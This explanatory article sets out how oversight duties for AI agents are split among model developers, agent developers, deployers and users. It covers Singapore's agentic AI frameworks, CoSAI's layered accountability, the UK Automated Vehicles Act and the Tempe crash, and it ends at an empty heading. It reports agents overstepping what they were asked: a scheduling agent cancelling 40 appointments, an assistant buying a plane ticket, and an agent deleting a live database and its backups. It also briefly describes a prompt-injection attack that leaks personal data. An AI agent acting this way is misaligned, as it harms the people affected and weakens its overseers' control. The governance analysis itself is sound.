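# Assigning oversight duties when an AI agent does the task

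## The parties to an AI agent's work and the duties to be divided

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions, such as sending messages, changing records or making purchases, with little step-by-step direction from a person. When an employee does that kind of work, law and management practice determine who gives the instructions, who checks the results, who can stop the work and who answers for mistakes. With an AI agent, one organization usually trains the model, another builds it into a product, a third puts the product to use, and somebody types the request. Nobody has yet settled how these parties should divide the duty of overseeing the agent.

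Definitions of "agent" vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used products. To qualify, a product had to make consequential decisions without continuous user input, pursue a broad goal through several steps of its own, change things in its surroundings as well as converse, and cope with incomplete instructions. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI white paper, treats agency as a matter of degree, with no sharp line at which a program becomes an agent and needs to be overseen as one.

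### One request, five parties

Suppose a clinic's receptionist asks the scheduling agent to free up Friday, expecting it to offer that day's patients other dates. The agent cancels all 40 appointments instead.

The company that trained the model is the model developer. The agent developer is the software firm that turned the model into a product by adding instructions, an interface and access to the clinic's calendar. The clinic is the deployer because it put the agent to use in its own operations. The receptionist is the user because she or he gave the agent this task. The 40 patients are third parties because the agent's actions affected them, but they took no part in building, deploying or instructing it.

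The case is invented, but the arrangement is common, as most of the products that Staufer and colleagues examined run on another company's model, usually from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The task is ordinary too. In *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*, Kayser (2026) reported in November that Amazon's agents for health systems could now manage patients' calls on their own, handling an appointment and a prescription refill in one conversation. The agents pass urgent calls, frustrated callers and requests for a human to staff. Even this handover involves both the supplier, whose software has to detect when a person is needed, and the health system, which has to have someone free to take the call.

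Shavit and colleagues gave an early example of why responsibility is hard to assign. A user asks an AI assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. The model developer could have made the model more reliable, the "system deployer" could have blocked purchases without explicit approval, and the user could have declined to let the assistant make purchases. Even the airline could have required a human's consent. Each can therefore blame the others, and in the worst case the party blamed could not reasonably have prevented the outcome.

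Shavit and colleagues propose agreeing beforehand on what a prudent developer, deployer and user would do, so that after a harm it is possible to determine who fell short. They also want at least one person or organization to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. But they decline to prescribe how responsibilities should be allocated, and their term "system deployer" broadly covers whoever builds and operates the product around the model. In the clinic's case, both the software firm and the clinic could qualify. Shavit and colleagues expressly leave aside how two organizations in one role should split the work.

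### Four kinds of responsibility

Some of the disagreement arises because "responsible" has more than one sense. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four, adapting a scheme by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

Causal responsibility is the broadest kind. A party is a cause of an outcome if its conduct was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. By this test, the causes include the receptionist's short request, the model's reading of "free up" as "cancel", the firm's decision to let one request trigger 40 cancellations, and the clinic's decision to give the agent full control of the calendar. With so many causes, we can't tell from causation alone who should have done what.

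Role responsibility means the tasks and duties that come with a position. It is forward-looking, so the clinic's manager has a duty to check the agent's permissions whether or not anything goes wrong. According to Porter and colleagues, software can have tasks but no legal or moral duties, so nobody can discharge a duty by handing it to the agent.

Legal liability is the obligation to pay compensation or bear a penalty after something has gone wrong. If a canceled appointment delays a patient's diagnosis, a negligence claim in a common-law country must show that the defendant owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm within the scope of that duty. Fewer people can bring a contract claim, because contractual duties are generally owed only between the parties who signed. The clinic may have a contract with the software firm, but its patients almost certainly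 do not.

A party is morally responsible for an outcome only if it caused the outcome, could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the result. It deserves blame only if it also fell short of some duty or standard of care. A receptionist who caused the trouble but had no warning that the agent might cancel without rebooking may deserve no blame.

The four are linked. In Porter and colleagues' scheme, liability requires both a legal duty and a causal contribution, though strict liability, which needs no proof of carelessness, loosens the link. Assigning duties beforehand therefore influences who pays later but doesn't determine it. A party can neglect an oversight duty for months and owe no compensation if no harm results.

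Porter and colleagues add that an assigned duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the holder's abilities and support, and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. Assignments that ignore achievability tend to produce what they call a "liability sink", where the human nearest the accident (in the clinic, the receptionist) absorbs the liability for failures that began much earlier.

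### The tasks and two ways to hand them out

An oversight task is work that keeps an agent in check, and an oversight duty is an obligation to carry one out. The seven practices that Shavit and colleagues propose work well as a first list of tasks. The clinic column is illustrative.

| Oversight task | In the clinic | Who could do it, according to Shavit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether the agent suits the job | Try bulk requests on a dummy calendar | System deployer or user |
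| Limit actions and require approval | Allow no more than five cancellations without a yes from staff | Model developer, system deployer or user |
| Set default behavior | Ask when a request has two readings | Model developer and system deployer |
| Keep a readable record | List every change to the calendar | System deployer |
| Monitor automatically | Run a second program that flags a burst of cancellations | System deployer or user |
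| Make the agent traceable | Attach a label that leads to whoever answers for it | No party named |
| Stop the agent | Provide a stop button | System deployer provides it for the user; the data center operator is a backstop |

The list's makers say it is incomplete, since it omits protection against attackers who hijack an agent. Incident reporting could also be added.

Several rows list more than one party, and there are two ways to choose between them. Role-based allocation sorts the parties into categories and gives each category a fixed set of duties, as the EU's AI Act does with "providers" and "deployers". Task-based allocation gives each task to the party best able to do it, which is the approach of several reports from Singapore.

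Assigning duties by role is predictable, because a company can look up its category before it signs a contract and an injured patient's lawyer can look it up afterwards. However, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), reporting on a workshop of 30 specialists in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, found that existing duties attach to roles and sectors that do not neatly match an agent's whole workflow. One agent may combine a model, plug-ins, stored memory and subordinate agents from different suppliers. Responsibility also depends on context. Shavit and colleagues suggest that more of it may fall on the doctor when a diagnostic agent is used in a hospital, and more on the maker when a diagnostic app is sold to consumers.

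Task-based allocation can reflect such differences, but somebody has to establish who is able to do what, and a task that two parties could do may end up with neither.

Opinions differ on who should bear the most responsibility. The 272 experts who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assigned the highest responsibility for addressing risks to developers of general-purpose AI, and at most a moderate share to users. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the final responsibility on the end user, who chose to use the whole chain of services. Both views rank whole parties, while *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) comes closer to dividing duties by task. According to that paper, the model developer can most reliably keep a model from reproducing sensitive training data, but cannot fully anticipate risks that arise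 only from a particular set of tools in a particular workplace. This approach seems more useful because the best-placed party changes from one risk to the next.

### Why agents strain any division

Users rarely spell out everything they want. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 48 computer tasks with complete instructions and then with the goal, context or rules unclear or missing. They paired five models with four harnesses, the software that feeds a model information and runs its tools. When the rules were unclear or missing, the agents' completion rate was only 2.1 percentage points lower than with full instructions, but their compliance with the rules fell by 73 points. Part of that drop was unavoidable because the graders applied rules even when the agents hadn't been given them. Still, users can infer little from a finished task about whether the agent followed the rules.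 Huang and colleagues also estimate that answering the agents' requests for clarification would have helped them complete unfinished work but left most of the violations in place. Someone therefore has to supply the rules in advance, and in the clinic the person typing may not know that one is missing.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in software maintenance. They wrote 2,208 versions of 69 routine requests, varying how clearly each stated the action, the target and the stakes. In 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs in which an agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or did more than the job required. Signs that a mistake would spread to shared systems barely reduced how often agents went ahead. The researchers had switched off confirmation prompts, so the figures describe agents acting without human confirmation. They also describe a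 2026 case in which an agent at PocketOS, reportedly working on a test system, deleted the live database and its backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

An agent may also act faster than a person can review, as Jenkins and colleagues point out, and approval prompts do not necessarily solve this. Ji and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve 93 percent of permission requests, a rate that may reflect good requests or tired users. Stopping an agent can also leave a task half done. If the receptionist halts the agent after 20 cancellations, half the patients have lost their appointments and somebody must work out which ones. Shavit and colleagues propose that agents prepare a fallback before they start, such as an automatic message to the people affected. Many products offer much less. Staufer and colleagues found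 a documented way to pause or stop the agent in only 20 of the 30 products they examined, and on some business platforms the only choice was to stop every agent at once.

Agents can also change after testing. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes behavior that drifts as an agent accumulates interactions, and a supplier can replace the underlying model at any time. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the same change of harness raised one model's success and lowered another's. A clinic's test in March is therefore weak evidence of how the agent will behave in June if either software company has changed its part. An assignment of duties that names a tester is incomplete unless it also names who must announce changes.

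Control over an agent is also split. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's agent builder, which lets business customers assemble agents from templates. Both the platform and the customer shape the finished agent, but the platform cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot inspect the model. Reed and colleagues find the same mismatch along the whole chain, where developers know their models' weaknesses and users know how the models will be used, but neither has the other's knowledge. Contracts could provide for sharing this information, though confidentiality often hinders it. Reed and colleagues would keep the organization that uses the agent primarily responsible to its regulator, and hold suppliers accountable according to their knowledge, control and contribution to the risk.

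### Four questions to put to an assignment

Jenkins and colleagues hold that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, access to the relevant facts, authority to act, and procedures to follow. Those conditions concern the overseer's abilities. This reference uses its own test for each case, adding the overseer's incentives and the position of the person harmed.

1. Can the party see what it needs to know? The evidence may sit in logs that another company holds.
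2. Can it act in time? This takes both the technical means and the authority, before the damage is done.
3. Does it lose if it fails? Monitoring costs money, and Reed and colleagues warn that careful monitoring also creates evidence against whoever does it, which makes ignorance attractive.
4. Can an outsider find it? A patient knows the clinic's name and has probably never heard of the software firm.

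Suppose the clinic gives the receptionist the duty to approve bulk cancellations. The receptionist can see the problem only if the screen shows that 40 appointments are about to be cancelled, and can act in time only if the agent waits for an answer. The software firm controls both. The receptionist could lose a job over the mistake, while the firm may lose nothing unless its contract with the clinic makes it liable. Patients will also go to the receptionist first. The receptionist can reasonably keep the duty, but only if the firm has a duty to build the warning and the pause.

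## The Singapore reports that divide oversight task by task

The most detailed attempt to assign each oversight task to a particular party came out of a scientific meeting in Singapore in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies, government institutes and universities, contributed to the resulting 2026 Singapore Consensus, which sets priorities for AI safety research. A companion report on AI agents compares what developers already do with what governments recommend. It describes its findings as exploratory because there is less agreement about agents than about more established AI risks.

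The companion report arranges ten principles by the stages of an agent's life:

- Design: least privilege (the agent gets no more access than its current task needs), traceable identity (others can establish which agent acted, and for whom) and auditability (authorized people can reconstruct what it did).
- Testing and release: validated deployment (the agent meets criteria suited to its autonomy and setting), adversarial resilience (it withstands attacks) and multi-agent stability (agents working together do not set off failures that none would cause alone).
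- Operation: runtime assurance (the agent still behaves as it did when approved), interruptibility (people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse it), legibility (people can understand its decisions) and human oversight (people decide at set points).

The report lists duties for particular parties under each of its ten principles. Agent developers and deployers have duties under all ten, cloud platforms under four, model developers under two and outside evaluators under one. Users have none, so the clinic's receptionist has only the duties that the clinic assigns. That makes it harder to turn the receptionist into the "liability sink" that Porter and colleagues describe.

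### Five tasks in the clinic

The table gives the duties under five of the principles, leaving out those that the report labels as shared.

| Principle | Agent developer | Deployer | Other parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable identity | Build the system that issues credentials; have agents carry proof of who authorized them and for what | Set identity policies; manage credentials and recheck them when the agent or model changes | Model developer: document the model's origin and abilities, and signal material changes. Cloud platform: tie credentials to one environment, so that they are useless elsewhere |
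| Auditability | Log inputs, tool use, results and reasoning; give users a view of what the agent did | Adapt the logs to the setting, guard them against tampering, and set up alerts | None named |
| Validated deployment | Build test environments and grading methods | Set the criteria, the level of autonomy, and the conditions for changing it | Outside evaluators: test the agent independently in realistic conditions |
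| Interruptibility | Build controls outside the agent's own reasoning, from slowing it down to shutting it off | Set the thresholds for intervening | None named |
| Human oversight | Build approval screens and pauses; use performance data to decide when to relax approvals | Choose the mix of oversight and match it to each action's risk | None named |

In the earlier example, the agent canceled 40 appointments when the receptionist asked it to free up Friday. If the parties have carried out their identity duties, the calendar shows that the agent made the cancellations on the receptionist's authority, rather than just recording them under the receptionist's login. The software firm builds this feature and the clinic manages it. The weak point is how the clinic learns of changes to the model. The model developer must signal material changes, but its customer is the software firm, and no party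 has a duty to pass the news on to the clinic. The report also does not specify who decides whether a change is material.

Auditability duties are easier to divide. The firm has to record enough for an investigator to learn whether the agent considered offering new dates and rejected the idea. The clinic has to protect those records, which contain patients' details and could attract attackers. This division works as long as the clinic can access the logs, but if they are stored only on the firm's servers, the clinic has to protect records it doesn't control.

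For validated deployment, the firm would supply a dummy calendar and the clinic would set the standard for passing, such as no cancellation without an offer of another date. But under this principle only outside evaluators have an express duty to run the tests, and nobody has a duty to hire one, so nobody may be responsible for this task. A hospital group might hire an evaluator anyway, but a small clinic probably would not, and could assume that the firm had already tested bulk requests.

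Responsibility for interruptibility is also clearly divided at first. The firm builds a stop control that the agent can't disable, and the clinic decides what should trigger a pause, such as a burst of more than five cancellations. It is less clear who should restore the appointments after the stop.

Under human oversight, the report gives the same decision to two parties. The agent developer uses performance data to determine when approvals can be relaxed, while the deployer chooses the oversight and sets the agent's level of autonomy. If the agent performs well in 300 clinics, the developer might raise the number of cancellations it can make without approval from five to fifteen. A clinic whose elderly patients often miss text messages might have preferred to stay at five. The report has no rule for settling this. A workable rule would let the developer set the maximum and each clinic choose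 its own limit within it, which would not rise until the clinic agreed.

### The duties labeled "shared"

Each of the ten principles also has an item labeled "shared responsibilities". In four cases, the report assigns the duty to whoever controls the relevant part of the system. Whoever controls the product that people use must isolate the agent from other systems. Whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that distributes work among several agents, must keep the audit trail and human oversight coherent across them. Whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs must reverse the agent's effects when necessary.

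The other six items describe a need but don't specify who must meet it. One example is credentials that outlive a user's session. Suppose that on Thursday evening the receptionist tells the agent to keep contacting patients until everyone has a new date, then logs off and resigns. On Monday the agent is still acting on the authority of someone who has left. The companion report calls for clear policies on whether such credentials expire, transfer to someone else or need fresh authorization. It leaves the choice to "organisations", without specifying which one. The clinic knows the receptionist has left, but the firm's software determines whether the credential ends at logoff.

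The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends a firmer default. Authorizations should generally last only for a set time or session and not be transferable, and each agent's identity should be tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Under this approach, the receptionist's authorization would lapse, and a manager would have to renew it for the work to continue. Some patients might wait longer for a call, but the clinic would know who had authorized it.

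Independent monitoring is part of runtime assurance. The agent developer may build it, the cloud platform may provide it, or someone else may operate it separately. The report requires only that the monitoring not rely on the agent's own account of its behavior. Unless a contract names one of the three, each could reasonably assume that another is doing the monitoring.

Even a rule based on control can be hard to apply. The agent may run on a cloud company's servers while its effects appear in the clinic's calendar, and under the report, the duty to reverse them may belong to the deployer, the platform or both. The cloud company cannot know which patients have since booked elsewhere. The clinic can find out, but it may need a bulk-restore function that only the software firm can build. Restoring the calendar also doesn't tell patients who have read the cancellation message that their appointments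 are back on, and none of the ten lists of duties includes telling the people affected.

### What a deployer should ask of its suppliers

The companion report divides duties across the whole supply chain, whereas IMDA mainly advises the organization at the end of it, which deploys the agent. IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework on May 20, 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on June 5. The framework is a guide to emerging good practice, not a law, and IMDA calls it a living document. It starts from the principle that organizations deploying agents remain accountable for what the agents do, even when other companies supply the model, the platform or the tools. Under the framework, users also have some responsibilities, but the deployer should give them the information and training they need.

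IMDA treats an agent from an outside supplier as a risk factor in itself, because the deployer may see less of how it works and have less control over it. It advises the deployer to start by clarifying each party's obligations in the contract, particularly on security, performance guarantees and data protection. If the contract leaves gaps, the deployer should reconsider whether the use is within its tolerance for risk.

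Next, the deployer should make up for what it can't see by requiring the supplier to disclose the agent's capabilities and how the agent handles data. It should also ask for technical features, such as a separate identity for each agent, access keys limited to what the task requires, and logs of the tools and data the agent used. If the supplier can't provide these, IMDA suggests looking for another product, building one in-house or narrowing the agent's job, for instance by keeping it away from sensitive data.

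The pharmaceutical company MSD, one of the framework's case studies, takes the last approach. By default it confines agents built into outside suppliers' software to that software's own ecosystem. Each supplier has presumably tested its agent there, but perhaps not on actions that cross into another company's platform. The clinic could similarly let the agent propose calendar changes and have staff make them, but it would lose some of the time savings it bought the agent for.

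This advice suits buyers with bargaining power. A large hospital group can insist on logs and a performance guarantee, but a small clinic will usually get standard terms, though it can still refuse the product or limit its use. IMDA's example of an erroneous action is an agent that books appointments on the wrong date, which could affect a patient's health, so medical scheduling is too consequential for a deployer to skip these checks.

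### One accountable party for each component

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS Open, tries to eliminate overlapping accountability. *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which CoSAI's board approved on May 26, sorts the components of an AI system into five layers (business use, information, application, platform and model) and calls for exactly one accountable party for each component, even if several parties work on it. For example, the application developer must build a way for humans to override an agent, while the organization using the agent is accountable for the policy and training on when to override.

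CoSAI illustrates the scheme with an attacker who uses a malicious instruction to make a customer-service chatbot reveal personal data. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to such instructions and for documenting its known weaknesses. The cloud platform is responsible for the barriers that keep the damage from spreading. The application developer is responsible for checking incoming text and limiting data access, and the deploying organization for deciding which data the chatbot could reach. Dividing responsibility this way is more useful than looking for a single culprit, because each of the four parties knows which safeguard to repair.

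The single-party rule becomes harder to maintain as agents become more autonomous. CoSAI grades autonomy from L0, where the software only provides information, to L5, where people review its decisions afterward. At L0 and L1, the user or organization is accountable for the agent's actions. At L2 and L3, where people approve the agent's plans or watch it work, the application developer is accountable. CoSAI gives up the rule at L4 and L5, where a clear answer matters most, and splits accountability between the application developer and the company that supplies the agent platform.

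The shift also gives the clinic an awkward incentive to turn off approvals. That is the riskier choice, but it moves the agent up the scale and reduces the clinic's accountability for the agent's behavior. The clinic still answers for setting the agent's boundaries and for arranging how to step in. Moving accountability to the supplier makes sense when the supplier advertises an agent that needs no supervision. When the customer ignores a recommended approval step, IMDA's approach, in which the deployer stays accountable throughout, seems better.

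CoSAI is more specific about proof than the other two documents. It calls for quarterly tests of the override at L2 and L3, and for tests of the off switch at L4 and L5 every month or after each deployment. A supplier of agent platforms should provide documents on the agent's behavior and its override, together with an independent audit of its security controls. The clinic could request all of this without understanding how the model works. But CoSAI leaves penalties and compensation for a party's failure in its duties to law, contracts and company policy.

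### Where 272 experts place responsibility

These three documents record what their writers consider good practice. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, offers a wider range of opinion. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings and reasons, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks.

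For each risk, the experts scored seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). The researchers declared a consensus when more than 60 percent of the answers matched the median and at least 90 percent fell within one point of it. Developers of general-purpose AI had medians of 4 to 5 on nearly all the risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies on most. Deployers received moderate to high ratings on many risks. People affected by AI, whether or not they use it, mostly received 2 to 3, although the experts considered them and the users the most vulnerable.

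Agreement about the developers was particularly common for malicious use and for system safety, a group of risks that includes failures among interacting agents and AI pursuing the wrong goals. However, the experts disagreed about cloud companies and other infrastructure providers when it came to multi-agent failures. The researchers think more data would not resolve this disagreement, because it depends on how much weight people give to distant causes and where they think liability belongs. The companion report has the same gap, since it gives cloud platforms duties under four principles but not under multi-agent stability.

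The survey seems to conflict with the companion report, which gives model developers duties under only two principles. This is partly because the companion report mostly leaves out risks that agents inherit from their models, where much of the model developer's work lies. The survey also measured something different. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the results, defines responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, and the experts gave one score for all three. A score of 5 therefore doesn't show whether a model developer ought to do a task, is able to do it or would cause harm by neglecting it. Task-based allocation has to separate these.

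The categories are also too broad for the clinic. MIT defines a deployer as an entity that implements AI in products or services, for its own use or for customers, and a user as one that relies on AI without significantly modifying it. The clinic fits both definitions, and the software firm could be a deployer or a developer of specialized AI. The sample is also limited, since 79 percent of the experts came from Europe or North America, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The ratings are good evidence that many specialists want model developers and governments to keep the main burden, but they are weak evidence about who should test a calendar agent.

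### Voluntary lists and models that change

Companies can ignore all these lists, and the survey expresses doubt that voluntary action will be enough. A developer that slows down to improve safety bears the cost, while competitors and the public share the benefit. The survey also warns of an "accountability sink", in which many parties share a responsibility and none acts on it. The Singapore Consensus concedes much of this. It argues that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that companies need stronger incentives to use them.

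A customer could turn the lists into binding terms. For example, the clinic could require a monthly test of the off switch and end the contract if the firm skips it. A regulator or court might also consult the lists when deciding what a careful company would have done. However, patients are not parties to the clinic's contract, and they would struggle to find out about a test that nobody has to disclose. Of the four questions in the previous section, the lists help most with what a party can see and do. They do little to ensure that a party loses something if it fails, or to help an outsider find that party.

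A deployer may also follow every recommendation and still be unable to control what the model's provider changes or withholds. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) gives some evidence that the problem is common. Two-thirds of the technology executives in an IBM survey said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. The average score on an index of how much model developers disclose fell from 58 to 40 in 2025. It seems strange to give the deployer final authority when the provider knows about a weakness that the deployer doesn't.

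Wang would have the provider decide whether a dangerous capability is safe to release, since it sees the warning signs first, and the deployer decide whether a particular action may go ahead, since that depends on local facts. A model developer can't tell whether a company has approved the recipient of a confidential file, or which manager may grant a contractor emergency access. Wang thinks hidden weaknesses justify demanding better disclosure and warnings from the provider, but not giving it authority over every action.

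Wang responds to the objection that deployers vary in competence by arguing that providers can set minimum safeguards for everyone and leave local decisions to the deployer. Some customers would rather leave everything to their supplier, but they would still have to explain an accident to a regulator or a client. Wang concedes that a provider's own controls may be enough for a company that uses one supplier for nearly everything and gives its agents only low-risk internal work.

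Wang works for a company and prefers an approach called Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, which attaches the approval and the evidence to each action so that both are kept if the supplier changes. Wang acknowledges that closeness to this approach may bias the comparison. The paper's criteria also favor the deployer, since one of them is whether the party with authority bears the consequences. The distinction between releasing a capability and approving an action is still persuasive, because the clinic, unlike the model developer, knows that its Friday patients include people waiting for urgent results.

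But the right to decide is of limited use without the relevant information. The clinic's manager may approve a batch of messages without knowing that a model update last night changed how the agent interprets requests. The best protection is a limit that works whichever model is running. IMDA prefers such limits, advising deployers to block an agent's access to a tool instead of just instructing it not to use the tool. If the calendar blocks a sixth cancellation until a staff member approves it, the limit holds even if the clinic knows nothing about the model. But that limit would not catch an agent that began booking patients with the wrong specialist. Someone has to retest the agent to catch that, and they need to hear about the update to know a retest is due.

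## Britain's self-driving law and the safety driver in Tempe

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 backs its division of duties with penalties, unlike the voluntary Singapore and CoSAI lists. Parliament passed it after a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform. When a car drives itself, the Act moves the duty to drive properly from the person in the driver's seat to a company. Most of the Act is not yet in force, so nobody knows how well it will work.

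### How the Act moves the driver's duties

The Secretary of State, the responsible government minister, must authorize a car before it can drive itself on motorways while its owner reads. The car must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. Under the Act, a car travels autonomously if its equipment controls its motion and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately, so a car that is safe only because somebody watches it does not qualify. The minister judges safety against published principles, which must be designed to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

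The authorization is narrow. It specifies which feature does the driving, how that feature turns on and off, and the places and conditions in which the car passed the test. A car might pass for motorways but not for city streets.

Every authorized car must also have an "authorized self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for keeping the car up to the standard of the test. According to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide by the law firm CMS, this will usually be the manufacturer or developer. The company needs a good reputation, sound finances and the competence to do the job, and its name goes on a public register.

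If the car breaks a traffic rule while driving itself, the minister can impose civil sanctions on the company by ordering it to prevent a repeat, making it compensate road users, or fining it. The car has broken a rule if the same conduct would have been an offense, or led to a penalty charge, with a person in control. Regulators must assume that nothing can be proved about this imaginary driver's state of mind, so they needn't ask what the car intended.

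The owner is now the "user-in-charge", a person who is in the car and in a position to take control but is not controlling it. If the car speeds, the owner commits no offense. After the owner takes over, the immunity still covers a danger the car created just before, as long as the owner drives as a careful and competent driver would. However, an owner who relies on the immunity in court has to prove that the car was driving itself, which will probably require the car's records.

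At the end of the motorway, the car may issue a "transition demand", a request that the owner take control within a set period. The rules must ensure, as far as practicable, that anyone who could legally be in charge, including people with disabilities, can perceive the demand and has enough time to prepare and take over. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime and give another signal when the time runs out. An owner who ignores the demand loses the immunity when the period ends. But the car must also cope safely with an owner who doesn't respond, and the owner remains immune for any offense that results from its failure to do so. The company therefore can't escape responsibility by assuming that owners will always respond.

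Some cars will have no user-in-charge. A licensed operator then has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives roadworthiness and breakdowns as examples. The self-driving entity is still responsible for the driving unless the operator's failure wholly caused the infraction. Because of the word "wholly", two companies that both contributed can't each use the other as an excuse.

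The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires a single insurer to cover both the driver and any victim, as Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act* explains. That insurer pays first and then recovers the money from whoever is liable, according to Lewis Silkin's *Green light for self-driving cars* (2024). An injured cyclist therefore doesn't have to work out which company was at fault.

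| Duty | Moves, stays or new? | Who holds it while the car drives itself |
|---|---|---|
| Steer, signal and obey the speed limit | Moves | Self-driving entity |
| Watch the road | Moves | Self-driving entity, through the car's equipment |
| Keep the car up to the self-driving standard | New | Self-driving entity |
| Be fit and qualified to drive | Stays | User-in-charge |
| Avoid using a car in an obviously dangerous state | Stays | User-in-charge |
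| Pay tolls, and leave the car only where it may park | Stays | User-in-charge |
| Take over on request | New | User-in-charge |
| Handle breakdowns when nobody is in charge | Moves | Licensed operator |
| Pay an injured person first | Stays | Insurer |

The user-in-charge keeps only duties that a person can perform without watching the road. *Changing lanes* (Wallens, 2024) points out that staying sober is one of them, because the user must be able to resume control. Under the Act, the user's immunity also continues if the minister suspends the car's authorization and the owner could not reasonably have known. The clinic in the earlier example has no such protection when a model update changes how its scheduling agent behaves.

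### What is in force in late 2026

Ministers decide when each part of the Act takes effect. On May 15, 2026, they brought into force most of Part 5, which creates permits for taxi and bus services that use self-driving vehicles, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). They did not bring in the civil sanctions for breaking the permit rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. The provisions on authorization, self-driving entities, the user's immunity and operator licenses are not yet in force. Full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

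No car can be authorized until the safety principles take effect. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the UK government's consultation on a draft of them, closed on September 9. The draft doesn't cover the handover to the user, which the government is leaving to other rules. So it is still undecided how much time a person will get to put down a book and take the wheel, although the immunity depends on that time.

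Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in self-driving taxis in London on September 3, but they licensed the cars under the ordinary private-hire rules. According to Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, a licensed driver must be ready to intervene and remains legally responsible throughout the journey. At that point, no operator had completed the first stage of the driverless permit process in London. In October, the London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported that no fully autonomous passenger service had started in Europe.

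The Act's immunity would not protect the drivers in these taxis even if it were in force. Like the safety driver in Tempe, their job is to monitor the car in order to intervene, so the car is not traveling autonomously in the Act's sense.

### The safety driver in Tempe

In 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a highway in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own automated driving system. Uber had trained the safety driver behind the wheel to switch off the system and take avoiding action in an emergency.

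Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *What's my role?*, reconstruct the crash from public documents, including the report of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator. The software kept reclassifying the object ahead, and each time it lost the information about the pedestrian's path. It therefore failed to predict the collision in time. Its warning came late, and the safety driver was distracted.

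The investigators also found serious faults at Uber. The company had deactivated an automated braking system, had done little risk analysis for its experimental cars and had a poor safety culture. It had done little to monitor whether its safety drivers were paying attention. State and federal regulators were also at fault for inadequate oversight of such cars.

Ryan and colleagues count seven findings as contributing causes of the crash. Four concern Uber, and the others concern the safety driver, the pedestrian (who crossed illegally) and the regulators. Only the safety driver was convicted, after pleading guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The company settled with the victim's family without admitting liability, so no court decided whether it owed compensation.

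The researchers, all at the University of York, wanted a method to reveal this kind of imbalance. They begin with statements of the form "actor A is responsible for occurrence O", where an occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission. They list the people, organizations and AI systems involved, their tasks, and the resources each task needs. After drawing the links between them, they check every task against guidewords, asking whether it might be insufficient, misassigned, overloaded, duplicated, missing, late or incorrect.

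Uber made the safety driver in Tempe the final safety check. Her task was to intervene, and the resource she needed was a warning, which the driving system was supposed to supply. Once the warning is marked "late", the intervention is likely to be late too, however clearly Uber had assigned it to her. Uber had neglected much of what she needed to do the task. Its weak risk assessment contributed to the late warning, and it underestimated "automation complacency", the tendency to pay less attention to a system that one trusts.

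The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the system and its makers. The idea resembles the "liability sink" that Porter and colleagues describe, but it covers all blame, not only legal liability.

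Watching the road was the safety driver's job, and Ryan and colleagues consider her blameworthy for failing to do it, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But they argue that other people's failures increased the risk she carried. Their analysis has limits. They knew the outcome, and they treat Uber as a single actor because public documents don't name the individuals who made the decisions. They concede that judgments about moral accountability may be highly subjective.

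The method is probably more useful before an accident. In the clinic, the guideword "late" would reveal an approval screen that appears only after the cancellation messages have gone out. "Overloaded" would point to a receptionist who has to judge 200 approval requests a day while answering the phone.

### Whether the law could work for AI agents

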